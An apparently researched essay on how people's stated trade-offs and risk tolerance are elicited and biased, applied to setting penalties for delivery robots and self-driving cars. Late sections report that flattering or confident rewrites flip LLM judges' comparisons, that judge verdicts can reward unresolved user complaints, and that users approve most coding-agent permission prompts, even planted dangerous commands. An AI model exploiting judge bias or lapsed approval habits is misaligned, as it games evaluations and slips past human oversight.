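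Baron and Greene reduced the insensitivity further by asking people to name an amount of tax and a reduction in parkland purchases that mattered equally, rather than to say what they would pay for a given benefit. The robot company could similarly ask residents for a number of collisions and a number of deliveries that matter equally. Dividing the number of deliveries by the number of collisions gives k, and the company doesn't need to work out which ranges the residents had in mind.

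### Do importance ratings have a hidden range?

The experiments assume that people should be thinking about the options in front of them. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suspected that when people call something important, they instead have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to change it when an option is removed. Someone who says that safety matters more than speed may be thinking of all the accidents a robot could cause. In that case, their fixed weight makes sense, and the designer has applied it to the wrong range.

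Monat proposes asking people what that range is. In an experiment, he asked 42 graduate students and university staff for a terrible and an excellent car price, used these as the ends of the scale, and combined the scores with plain importance ratings. The three cars were priced within 1 per cent of each other, and with this method every participant's weights favoured the one that was better on everything except price. Swing weights did almost as well at picking the best car, but for 14 per cent of participants they ranked the other two in what Monat considered the wrong order. Two-thirds of participants preferred giving importance ratings.

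The experiment was a favourable test because Monat chose options with nearly equal prices, where ordinary scales do worst. Von Nitzsch and Weber also found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than weights based on stated ranges. A harder problem for penalties is that people's ranges differ. The terrible price was $22,000 for one of Monat's participants and $60,000 for another. If one resident thinks of 10 collisions a year as terrible and another thinks of 100, the same importance rating gives penalties that differ tenfold. The designer would need to record each person's range and convert each answer separately.

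### Equal weights and long lists

People also tend to give different attributes similar weights, which psychologists call the equalising bias. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, tested five methods on 146 students who were choosing a form of public transport. Swing weighting, sharing out points and a rating method called SMART all produced more of the bias than two methods that compare attributes in pairs. Swing weighting therefore helps with ranges but is among the worse methods for equalising bias. Sorting the attributes into groups first reduced the bias with all five methods.

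Similar weights are a particular problem for safety, where the right ratio between weights may be in the thousands. Pöyhönen found that people limit their answers to the numbers that a method suggests, and concluded that these numbers often reflect little more than a ranking. Some forms also prevent people from stating a large penalty. Someone who divides 100 whole points between completing a trip and avoiding a crash can't give a ratio above 99 to 1. If she is indifferent at a crash risk of 1 in 1000, her k is 999, which she can't express on this form.

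An attribute also gets more total weight when the form lists its parts separately, which is called the splitting bias. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, explain it by supposing that people start from equal weights and adjust too little towards their real views. They asked employees of an electric utility to weight the environmental and economic effects of plans for expanding the power system, once in a single list and once in groups. The differences between the two sets of weights fitted this explanation.

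For example, suppose someone's true weights are 80 per cent for avoiding collisions and 20 per cent for avoiding delay, a ratio of 4, but she starts from equal weights and moves only halfway to her true ones. On a form with two items, she gives collisions 65 per cent and delay 35 per cent, a ratio of 1.9. If the form lists collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and cars separately, she starts from 25 per cent for each of the four items. She then gives the three kinds of collision a total of 77.5 per cent and delay 22.5 per cent, a ratio of 3.4. Her penalty for collisions relative to delay has nearly doubled, and it is closer to her true one because the longer list happens to offset her tendency to equalise. Splitting delay into three items instead would have made the penalty even lower than on the first form.

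This complicates the case for asking about each harm separately. Koopman's separate limits don't have to add up to a fixed total, so splitting the harms needn't raise their combined weight. But the bias can affect answers on a form that asks people to divide points between harms and benefits. Pöyhönen criticised early studies of splitting for drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages, which can hide very different patterns. A later experiment by Pöyhönen and colleagues confirmed that the structure of the list changes individuals' weights. In another experiment, people who knew more about the method showed less bias.

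### Where the question starts

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to an initial number. SMART starts by giving the least important attribute a low score and works up, while swing weighting starts at 100 for the most important and works down. Rezaei (2020), in *Anchoring bias in eliciting attribute weights and values in multi-attribute decision-making*, compared students' estimates under both methods with the actual results and found anchoring in each. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, found that the strength of the bias differed between the two methods. Despite their opposite starting points, both methods gave too much weight to the less important attributes and too little to the more important ones, so if safety matters most, its weight would be too low.

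Trade-off questions have a less obvious starting point. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, studied 336 people choosing a flat by rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops. A typical question asks how far the rent would have to fall from its highest level to be worth as much as the shortest commute. If people start from the highest rent and stop too soon, a small saving seems to make up for the commute, so the attribute they adjust, here rent, gets too much weight.

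Each participant answered one set of questions that used their most important attribute as the reference and another that used their least important. The average weights were 0.592, 0.272 and 0.135 with the first set, and 0.553, 0.331 and 0.116 with the second. The top attribute counted 2.2 times as much as the middle one with the first set and 1.7 times as much with the second. Some individuals' weights changed far more, and one participant's middle weight differed by 0.66. The researchers recommend combining both sets of questions, which gave weights of about 0.58, 0.30 and 0.12. This is probably a sensible compromise, but a result between two biased answers may not be the person's real preference.

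For the delivery robots, the effect could make the penalty too high or too low. Suppose a resident thinks 5 collisions are as bad as losing 10,000 deliveries, so k is 2,000, but she works up from zero to each answer and stops a fifth short. If she is asked how many collisions the company would have to prevent to justify losing 10,000 deliveries, she says 4, which gives a k of 2,500. If she is asked how many extra deliveries would make up for 5 more collisions, she says 8,000, which gives a k of 1,600.

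In a study of 320 people, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, found that the analyst's first suggestion for the midpoint of a scale changed the value people gave to other levels. Leaving out the suggestion, or adding one from the opposite direction, reduced the effect. A designer who suggests that 50 injuries are half as bad as 100 could therefore influence whether the penalty grows in proportion to the number of injuries.

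### Ten to one in Philadelphia

Most of these experiments used students or online volunteers, who had little at stake, but officials in Philadelphia stated a penalty weight for a system that went into use. The city's probation and parole department supervised about 50,000 people, with 150 to 200 per officer in a typical unit. It asked researchers to forecast who would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years, so it could give those people closer supervision and more help.

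Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009), in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, first asked the officials how bad each kind of error would be. Missing a future murderer seemed very bad to them. A false alarm did not trouble them much, because it mainly meant paying for extra services, which might be a good idea anyway. "When pushed to quantify" these views, they broadly agreed that a miss was about 10 times as bad as a false alarm.

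The researchers used a random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees. They built in the ratio by changing the mix of charged and uncharged people whose records they used to grow each tree. The forecasts for 30,000 people, 322 of whom were later charged, were as follows.

| | Later charged | Not charged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 137 | 1,764 (false alarms) |
| Not flagged | 185 (misses) | 27,914 |

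The system flagged 43 per cent of the people who were later charged. Of all the people it flagged, 7.2 per cent were charged, or about 13 false alarms for each correct one, compared with 1.1 per cent of everyone in the data. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, had correctly identified only one person.

Berk and colleagues also tried ratios from 7 to 1 to 12 to 1 and report that the results did not change enough for anyone involved to express misgivings. This suggests that the exact figure within that range mattered little to the officials. It doesn't show that 10 to 1 was right, or that 2 to 1 or 100 to 1 would have made no difference.

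A cost ratio implies a threshold for acting. If a miss costs r times as much as a false alarm and the probability of a charge is p, then flagging someone is worthwhile when p × r is greater than 1 − p, or

p > 1/(1 + r).

This has the same form as the indifference point for a crash penalty. In *The Role of Race in Forecasts of Violent Crime* (Berk, 2009), the ratio was about 20 to 1. But the forecasts also covered people who became victims of murder or attempted murder, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's values had changed.

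| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Flag someone when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 7 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 12 | 7.7% |
| 20 | 4.8% |

Berk and colleagues instead treated the ratio as a target for the number of errors of each kind. They adjusted the forecasts by trial and error until there were 9.5 false alarms for every miss, which they describe as very close to the target of 10 to 1. But counting a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm does not require errors to occur in that proportion. If 1,000 people each have a 10 per cent risk, that weighting means flagging them all, with about 900 false alarms and no misses. If each has a 9 per cent risk, it means flagging nobody, with about 90 misses and no false alarms.

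Under the officials' ratio, which counts each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 10, the system's errors carry a total penalty of 1,764 + 1,850 = 3,614. Flagging nobody would have carried a penalty of 3,220, so the department would have done better without the forecasts, unless it flagged a smaller group at higher risk. The system does better than flagging nobody only if a miss is weighted at least 12.9 times as heavily as a false alarm, or 14.9 times on a separate sample of about 33,000 people. Even these thresholds assume that the extra services prevent every crime by the people correctly flagged, and nobody had tested the services in a trial when the study appeared.

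The officials might reasonably reply that their ratio was too low. If extra services are worthwhile anyway, a false alarm does almost no harm, and the ratio should be far above 10. A 2017 digest of the study, the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Forecasting Murder Within a Population of Probationers and Parolees*, describes the comparison as one between someone being killed and someone getting more supervision and services than they needed, and ten to one looks low for that. There is no evidence that the equalising bias or an anchor on a round number explains the low ratio, because nobody asked the officials in a second way or with different amounts.

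The ratio also depends on what happens to the people the system flags. Philadelphia's judges later asked to use the forecasts in bail decisions, where a false alarm could mean keeping someone in jail who would not have been charged with murder. At 10 to 1, a judge would detain anyone with a risk above 9.1 per cent, and could wrongly detain up to ten people for each one who would have been charged. If wrongly detaining someone is 50 times as bad as giving them services they don't need, the ratio falls from 10 to 0.2, and the threshold rises to 83 per cent.

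## Do people give the same answer when they choose, price and rate?

People often give different answers depending on whether they choose, price or rate. Many choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they turned down, which psychologists call preference reversal. A designer who collects choices could therefore arrive at a different penalty from one who asks the same people for prices.

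### The likely win and the long shot

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets that had almost the same expected value but very different odds and payoffs. In one pair, the "likely win" offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, an expected value of $3.95. The "long shot" offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2, an expected value of $3.94.

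In one experiment, 173 students chose a bet from each of six such pairs. About an hour later they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. They had chosen the likely win about half the time, and in 83 per cent of those cases they asked more for the long shot. Most students (73 per cent) did this every time they had chosen the likely win.

The students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them, so they weren't simply indifferent. Carelessness doesn't explain the reversals either. Choices were split about evenly, so random slips should have produced as many reversals in the opposite direction, but students who had chosen the long shot asked more for the likely win only 6 per cent of the time. Predicted reversals were less common when another group named the most they would pay for each bet, because buyers put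 much lower prices on the long shots than sellers did.

The effect also appeared when people played for real money. Fourteen students answered every question three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played the bets. To encourage honest pricing, the experimenter spun a roulette wheel to set an offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, the student sold the bet for the amount of the offer, and otherwise played it. Exaggerating the price brought no advantage, because it affected only whether the sale happened, not how much the student received. Even so, 11 of the 14 students reversed at least once.

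Lichtenstein and Slovic then tried to get these 11 students to change an answer. Six did after a little persuasion. Three did only when the experimenter showed how their answers could cost them money. Suppose a student values the long shot at $7 and the likely win at $4, but would rather play the likely win. The experimenter sells her the long shot for $7, swaps it for the likely win, and buys that back for $4. She is $3 poorer, has neither bet, and should be willing to start again. The last two students understood this and still insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

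### A casino and two sceptical economists

The most useful experiment for studying machine penalties included losing bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, set up a game in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 people, including seven professional dealers, played with their own money. In one pair of losing bets, players chose between a 7 in 12 chance of losing 17 chips and a 2 in 12 chance of losing 97, with small wins otherwise. Both bets had an expected loss of 7 chips. Later, players said how many chips they would pay to get rid of each bet.

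When players chose the rare large loss over the frequent small one, they still offered more to get rid of the rare large loss in 76 per cent of cases. But players chose the frequent small loss 68 per cent of the time, so these reversals made up only about a quarter of the pairs analysed. The researchers also left out about a third of the pairs of losing bets, mostly because players had priced one of the two bets as if it were worth having.

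The economists David Grether and Charles Plott doubted preference reversals and tried to eliminate them in experiments. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed 13 possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion and the earlier experimenters being psychologists, whom students might suspect of deceiving them. Their experiments controlled for many of these, but the reversals remained and were more common among students who played for real money.

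| Experiment | Stakes | Predicted reversals | Opposite reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, selling prices | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, buying prices | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, selling prices | Real | 56% | 11% |
| Casino, favourable bets | Real | 81% | 10% |
| Casino, losing bets | Real | 76% | 20% |
| Grether and Plott | Imaginary | 56% | 11% |
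| Grether and Plott | Real | 70% | 13% |

For favourable bets, the predicted column shows how often people priced the long shot higher when they chose the likely win. The opposite column shows how often they priced the likely win higher when they chose the long shot. For losing bets, the predicted reversal is the one described above, in which people choose the rare large loss but offer more to avoid it.

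Practice with feedback reduces preference reversals. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Cox and Grether had people bid for the bets in repeated auctions. Reversals appeared in the first round, but by the fifth the bids largely agreed with the choices. Survey respondents are in the same position as first-round bidders, because they answer once and never see the consequences.

### Why the answers differ

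Lichtenstein and Slovic explain this as a form of anchoring. Someone who has to name a price in dollars starts from the amount they could win, $16 for the long shot, and doesn't lower it enough to allow for the chance of not winning. The likely win needs hardly any adjustment, so its price comes out about right. People choosing between the two bets have no such starting point and can compare them feature by feature. The general principle, which psychologists now call scale compatibility, is that a feature counts for more when it is on the same scale as the answer.

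The buying-price experiment supports this account. Across 49 pairs, the ratio of the two prizes predicted how many people would price the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but was unrelated to how many would choose it. The sizes of the possible losses affected choices but not prices. Eye-tracking has since shown that people look more at probabilities when they choose and more at amounts when they bid. Ratings seem to resemble choices in this respect, since earlier work by Lichtenstein and Slovic found that probabilities mattered most in both.

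The losing bets also rule out the explanation that people ask high prices because they like to gamble or are bargaining. People with either motive would have offered too little to get rid of a bet with a small chance of a large loss, but the casino players offered too much.

Another explanation, the prominence effect, concerns choice instead of pricing. When people choose, they tend to pick whichever option is better on the most important feature, partly because this is easy to justify. When they fill in a missing number to make two options equal, they give the other features more weight. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) demonstrated this in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* with two road-safety programmes. One would leave 500 casualties a year and cost $55 million, and the other would leave 570 and cost $12 million. About two-thirds of people chose the safer programme, which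 implies that preventing a casualty is worth at least $614,000 (the extra $43 million divided by 70). Other people saw the same figures without the safer programme's cost, and filled in the amount that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4 per cent gave a figure above $55 million, so nearly all of them valued preventing a casualty at $614,000 or less.

Scale compatibility could produce this result too, because the missing number was a cost. Replacing the money prizes with something else, such as a cinema pass, is one way to separate the explanations. If people start from the prize when they name a price, reversals should become rarer, because a cinema pass isn't already in dollars. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky found in 1990 that reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent with non-cash prizes. Scale compatibility therefore seems to explain a good part of the effect, but not all of it.

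Some economists suspected that the prices were accurate and that people's preferences really are circular. *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) tested this by adding a sure amount of money to each pair of bets. The student who chooses the likely win but prices it at $4 and the long shot at $7 would also choose between each bet and a sure $5. If she prefers the long shot to $5, and $5 to the likely win, her prices are accurate and her preferences are circular. If she prefers $5 to the long shot, her price of $7 was too high, and if she prefers the likely win to $5, her price of $4 was too low.

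Only 10 per cent of the reversals were circular. People had overpriced the long shot in about 66 per cent, underpriced the likely win in 6 per cent, and done both in 18 per cent. The roulette-wheel method rewards honest prices only if people obey the rules of expected utility, so the researchers instead told participants that they would play the bet they had chosen or the one they had priced higher.

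This result points to pricing as the main cause of reversals, but the set of options people see also matters. According to salience theory, people pay most attention to the outcomes in which the options differ most, so a gamble's value depends on what it is compared with. Under prospect theory, a gamble has the same value whether people see it alone or next to another, so the theory cannot explain reversals by itself. In *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021) tested the two theories against each other by offering the same pairs of lotteries twice, once with independent payoffs and once with both payoffs depending on the same random draw. Each lottery's own odds stayed the same, so prospect theory predicts the same choices both times. Inconsistent choices of the kind the money managers made were more than twice as common with independent payoffs, as salience theory predicts,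 but they did not disappear when the payoffs were linked.

Bruhin and colleagues classified 38 per cent of participants as following prospect theory, 34 per cent salience theory and 28 per cent expected utility. The salience group later reversed their preferences about 1.5 times as often as the other two groups. But the other two groups also reversed, which their theories do not allow, so comparison between options can't fully explain the reversals. Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals to the form of the answer combined with randomness in people's choices. This is compatible with the 1971 data, because those data rule out random error only as the sole cause.

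### Three questions about one robot

Asking people which of two behaviours they prefer is a choice task. Asking for a penalty is close to pricing, because the answer expresses the harm in units of the benefit. Asking for a budget is more like matching a probability, because people state the highest risk they would accept. Under expected utility, all three should give the same trade-off, because a budget and a penalty are two ways of describing it.

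Suppose a resident regards a collision as being as bad as losing 700 deliveries, so her true k is 700. At one junction, the delivery robots can wait for long gaps in the traffic, which loses the company 8 deliveries a month, or cross in short gaps, which adds a 1 in 100 chance of a collision each month. Crossing in short gaps has an expected loss equivalent to 0.01 × 700 = 7 deliveries, so she should prefer crossing to waiting. She should be willing to give up as many as 7 deliveries to avoid the risk, and should find losing 8 deliveries as bad as a collision risk of 8/700, or 1.14 per cent.

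Now suppose she chooses as expected utility predicts but makes the kind of adjustment error Lichtenstein and Slovic describe. When asked for a price, she starts from the full 700 deliveries and works down towards 7. Even if she covers 99 per cent of the distance, she stops at about 14. The probability question gives 5 per cent as an example, so she starts there, covers four-fifths of the distance to 1.14 per cent, and stops at 1.9 per cent.

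| Question | Her answer | Implied penalty k | What the robots do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the robots wait or cross? | Cross | Below 800 | Cross |
| How many deliveries would you give up to avoid a 1 in 100 chance of a collision? | 14 | 1,400 | Wait |
| What chance of a collision is as bad as losing 8 deliveries? | 1.9% | About 420 | Cross, even at nearly twice the present risk |

The company's robots would wait if it used her price and cross if it used her choice. The probability question is no more dependable, because with an anchor of zero instead of 5 per cent, she would have said about 0.9 per cent, and the robots would wait. Economists have found similar gaps between sure amounts and matched probabilities for the same gamble.

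The sizes of these errors are invented. The pricing error may also be smaller in practice because people don't normally measure collisions in terms of deliveries, so they have no obvious number to start from, as with the cinema pass. Asking what one collision is worth if it is certain to happen would avoid the adjustment for probability, but the answer could still have the problems of directly stated weights.

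A designer also can't assume that prices always give a higher penalty than choices. They probably do when the harm is rare and large, as in the casino. But in the road-safety problem, choices implied a higher value for preventing casualties than matching did. People may choose the safer of two robots because safety is the more important consideration, but then name a modest figure when asked what that safety is worth.

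### Ratings and rankings in language-model training

Developers who train language models on human judgements must also choose how to ask for them. An annotator can rate one response on a scale or pick the better of two. These tasks resemble the betting experiments only in procedure, because annotators judge the quality of a text rather than a gamble with prizes and probabilities. Any disagreement between ratings and choices may therefore have different causes than in those experiments.

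In *Peering Through Preferences*, an early comparison of ratings and choices, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for responses written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. They separately asked which of two responses was better, or whether the two were equal. The preferences implied by the ratings differed from the direct comparisons in 58 per cent of cases for human annotators and 59.4 per cent for GPT-3.5.

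Those rates overstate the inconsistency. If an annotator gave two responses a 5 and then preferred one of them, this counted as a disagreement, and a seven-point scale produces many ties. The disagreements also tended to involve responses that annotators saw as close in quality. But answers picked at random from the three possible verdicts would disagree only 67 per cent of the time. The researchers also found some systematic differences. Human annotators gave higher ratings to responses packed with more information but preferred accuracy in direct comparisons, which looks a little like the prominence effect.

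The method of judging also affected which system seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of several Alpaca responses. When people compared the responses, the system trained on comparisons beat the original Alpaca model by 11.2 percentage points, and the system trained on ratings beat it by 5.3. When people rated them, the margins were 4 points for the system trained on comparisons and 5 for the one trained on ratings.

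Later studies mostly examine language models as judges, since developers now widely use them in place of human annotators. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, asked five models to rank the possible answers to exam questions. Removing one wrong answer often changed the order of the others, much as people's preferences can depend on the set of options. When the models ranked from worst to best instead of best to worst, they exactly reversed their original order in only 28 to 45 per cent of cases.

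Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that comparisons were easier to manipulate than scores. They rewrote responses that a judge had rejected, making them sound more confident, elaborate or flattering without changing their content. The judge's preference flipped in about 35 per cent of comparisons, but only 9 per cent of cases when it scored each response separately. In another test, both responses followed every formatting instruction, so the correct verdict was a tie. The judges gave equal scores 85 to 93 per cent of the time, but declared a tie in at most 7 per cent of direct comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues recommend scores for tasks such as following instructions.

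Stable scores can also mean that the scale is too coarse to show a preference. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of models that judge speech, one judge's scores did not change when a recording was made louder, yet it picked the louder version 59 per cent of the time. Similarly, two driving behaviours could both earn a 6 on a seven-point safety scale but have very different crash rates.

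Comparing two responses can also give a different result from checking each for specific faults. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested models that revised responses with or without seeing users' complaints. Revisions made without the complaints fixed fewer of the problems, but a judge comparing the two versions preferred those revisions in most settings. The judge's preference may reflect other qualities that the check missed. Even so, training a model on those verdicts alone could reward it for leaving users' complaints unresolved.

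## Do people act on the risk tolerance they state?

People act only loosely on the risk tolerance they state. It barely predicts how they gamble in a laboratory, and only weakly predicts how much they drink, smoke or bet. They tend to want a self-driving car to be more cautious than they are when they drive, yet they approve nearly all of an AI agent's requests to act. Watching what people do can mislead a designer just as much as listening to what they say, because behaviour also depends on habit, circumstances and what people know about the risk.

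### Three kinds of measure

Researchers measure risk preference in three main ways. They ask people to describe themselves, for example as generally willing to take risks or as trying to avoid them. They ask how often people do risky things, for example how many drinks they had in the past week. Or they give people a laboratory task, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that earns more money with each pump until it bursts.

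Economists often call the choices in such tasks revealed preferences, because participants can win or lose real money. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, sum up the case for these tasks as "talk is cheap". Anyone can claim to be bold or careful on a questionnaire, because nothing depends on the answer. The difference between what people say they would do and what they do when the consequences are real is called hypothetical bias. But pumping up a balloon for small sums isn't everyday behaviour either. Reports of drinking and smoking come closer, although researchers have to trust that people report them accurately.

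*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, by Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, pooled 358 measures of all three kinds from 579,114 respondents. The respondents had answered at least some of the questions more than once, so the researchers could estimate reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that is not random error.

| Kind of measure | Reliability | Average correlation with others of the same kind |
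|---|---|---|
| Self-description | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Frequency of risky acts | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Laboratory tasks | 0.25 | 0.20 |

In a typical task, three-quarters of the differences between people are noise. The figure for frequency is an average over habits that differ widely in stability, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks, with risky driving among the less stable.

The average correlation across all pairs of measures was 0.17, and between measures of different kinds it was about 0.1 or less. If scores on two measures follow bell curves and correlate at 0.1, someone in the more cautious half on one has only a 53 per cent chance of being in the more cautious half on the other.

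Frey and colleagues found the same gap within a single group. In Basel and Berlin, 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 spent a day completing 39 measures, including self-descriptions, tasks played for money, and reports of risky activities such as drinking, smoking and gambling. Self-descriptions had an average correlation of 0.06 with task results and 0.13 with the reported activities. The tasks had an average correlation of only 0.03 with those activities. Self-descriptions were therefore a poor guide to risky activities, but a better one than the tasks.

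Whether people appeared to like risk depended on the task. Compared with someone who cares only about expected winnings, none of these participants were risk seeking in the balloon task, but 79 per cent were in a card game. A designer who used the same people's choices to set a machine's risk tolerance could therefore produce an overly cautious machine or a reckless one, depending on the task.

### How much of the disagreement is noise?

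Random error makes measures look less alike than they are, so some of the disagreement may be an illusion. If two measures have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, their expected correlation cannot exceed √(r₁ × r₂), even if they measure exactly the same thing. For a self-description and a task, the pooled figures give a ceiling of √(0.61 × 0.25) = 0.39. Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling estimates what error-free measures would show:

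0.1 / 0.39 = 0.26.

By this rough calculation, noise hides more than half of the agreement, but agreement is still low after correcting for it. Frey and colleagues corrected each pair of measures separately, using 109 participants who repeated the battery six months later. The correlations rose substantially, but the tasks remained clearly distinct from the other two kinds of measure. Some corrected correlations were far too high to trust, because dividing by a very low reliability inflates them. Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how well measures agreed. Whether two measures concerned the same area of life explained 11.2 per cent, so a designer who needs people's risk preferences for driving should at least ask about driving.

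People seem to have a fairly stable general attitude to risk. Frey and colleagues extracted a common factor from the 39 measures, and participants' scores on it correlated at 0.85 over six months. The factor explained much of the variation in several self-descriptions and reported activities, but little or none in the tasks.

Using real money doesn't guarantee a better measure of risk tolerance. People may change their strategy depending on a task's rules and presentation, and some tasks also reward skill with numbers. The prizes may be too small for people to care about. Larger stakes might help, though people still reversed their preferences between bets when the stakes were real.

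Research on impulsivity, which Frey and colleagues cite, suggests that self-reporting alone doesn't explain why people's self-descriptions agree with their reported habits. People's ratings of their own impulsivity correlate at about 0.5 with other people's ratings of them, while scores on laboratory tasks correlate with those outside ratings at only about 0.1.

If a designer wants to know which of two users is bolder, asking them is probably better than making them play a game. But the answers can only rank the users, because a rating alone doesn't determine a penalty k or a budget d.

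### How people drive and how they want to be driven

Researchers can compare stated and demonstrated preferences more directly when the machine does something people also do themselves. Many systems learn to drive from human demonstrations, which assumes that users want a car to drive as they do. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption with 15 students in a driving simulator.

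The students first drove a 9.6-mile course. In a later session, they rode through parts of it in a simulated self-driving car that used four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. The researchers did not tell them that one style was their own. They also changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that the students would not recognise quirks of the simulator. They scored how defensive each style was using features such as the distance to the car in front and the speed at junctions.

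On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own, but most believed they were choosing their own. In each of four driving situations, 80 to 93 per cent preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46 to 67 per cent were wrong about which style was closest. The correlation between how defensive they thought they were and how defensively they had driven was only 0.40.

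The gap was significant in only two of the four situations. In another, where students changed lanes around a slowing car, several had left more room than even the "defensive" car did, and the average choice was bolder than their own driving. One student, riding in a replay of their own driving, said the car "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

A study of fifteen students choosing among four styles is too small to establish how large the gap is between how people drive and how they want a car to drive, but later work also suggests that the two differ. In the simulator study *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), only some participants preferred a style like their own, and most preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic, though participants had difficulty telling the styles apart. People's own driving still gives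 some information about what they want, because *MAVERIC* (2023) found that their preferred style was related to both their driving and their personality. A designer could start from someone's driving and make it more cautious, but the right adjustment would differ between people and between junctions and motorways.

People who want a self-driving car to be more cautious than they are at the wheel are not necessarily inconsistent. Unlike a passenger, a driver knows when she is about to brake, and Basu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people prefer lower speeds when they aren't in control. Someone may sincerely accept more risk as a driver than as a passenger. Her driving would then accurately reflect the risk she accepts at the wheel, but a car that copied it would take more risk than she wants as a passenger.

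### Who rides in robotaxis

Surveys suggest that most Americans don't want to ride in a driverless car. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 71 per cent said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in one, and 5 per cent said they had done so (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Meanwhile, the robotaxi company Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

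These figures are compatible. The ride count includes repeat trips, so a fairly small group of regular customers could account for many of the rides. Most Americans who have never taken a robotaxi live where none operate, so never having ridden in one is weak evidence of their tolerance for risk.

Los Angeles is a better test because Waymo operates there. USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* describes a survey of 1,280 county residents between February and May 2026. Only 9 per cent considered driverless cars safe from accidents, and 5 per cent had used a driverless taxi in the past year. Only 12 per cent considered Uber and Lyft safe from accidents, but 28 per cent had used them. More than half of those users must therefore have given a less favourable answer about safety. They presumably wanted the trip more than they feared a crash. This suggests that people who decline to call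 a service safe may still use it.

People also choose robotaxis for reasons unrelated to crashes. In the survey, 21 per cent of women considered driverless services safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13 per cent for services with a driver. A designer who inferred a crash penalty from these women's bookings could mistake a wish to avoid drivers they don't know for a tolerance of collisions.

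Comfort with driverless cars is closely linked to having ridden in one. In the Pew survey, 40 per cent of those who had been in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5 per cent of those who had not. In a survey of 8,567 people by the TBD National Center, those with experience were about three times as likely to feel comfortable riding alone. A first ride may reassure people, or people who are already confident may be more likely to take one. Both surveys compare riders with non-riders, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

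### Approving an AI agent's requests

AI agents that write software often stop to ask permission, for example before they delete a file or run a command. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle these requests. Forty-eight per cent said they read the requests carefully. Sixty-two per cent said they would never let an agent access sensitive data, and 56 per cent said they would never give it root access, which means full control of the machine. But 21 per cent approved requests by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time.

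Usage data suggest that people are less cautious than they say they are. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. Users granted it more autonomy as they gained experience.

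Users may be careful even though they approve 97 per cent of requests, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. They also reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent submits for approval.

To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the figures to support its commercial decision to replace most prompts with an automated check.

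The fall from 17 to 5 per cent probably happened because the testers got used to clicking over 50 prompts, rather than because they minded the damage less. A system that learned penalties by treating each approval as a judgement that the benefit outweighed the risk would still infer a lower penalty late in the session than early on. For similar reasons, Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences.

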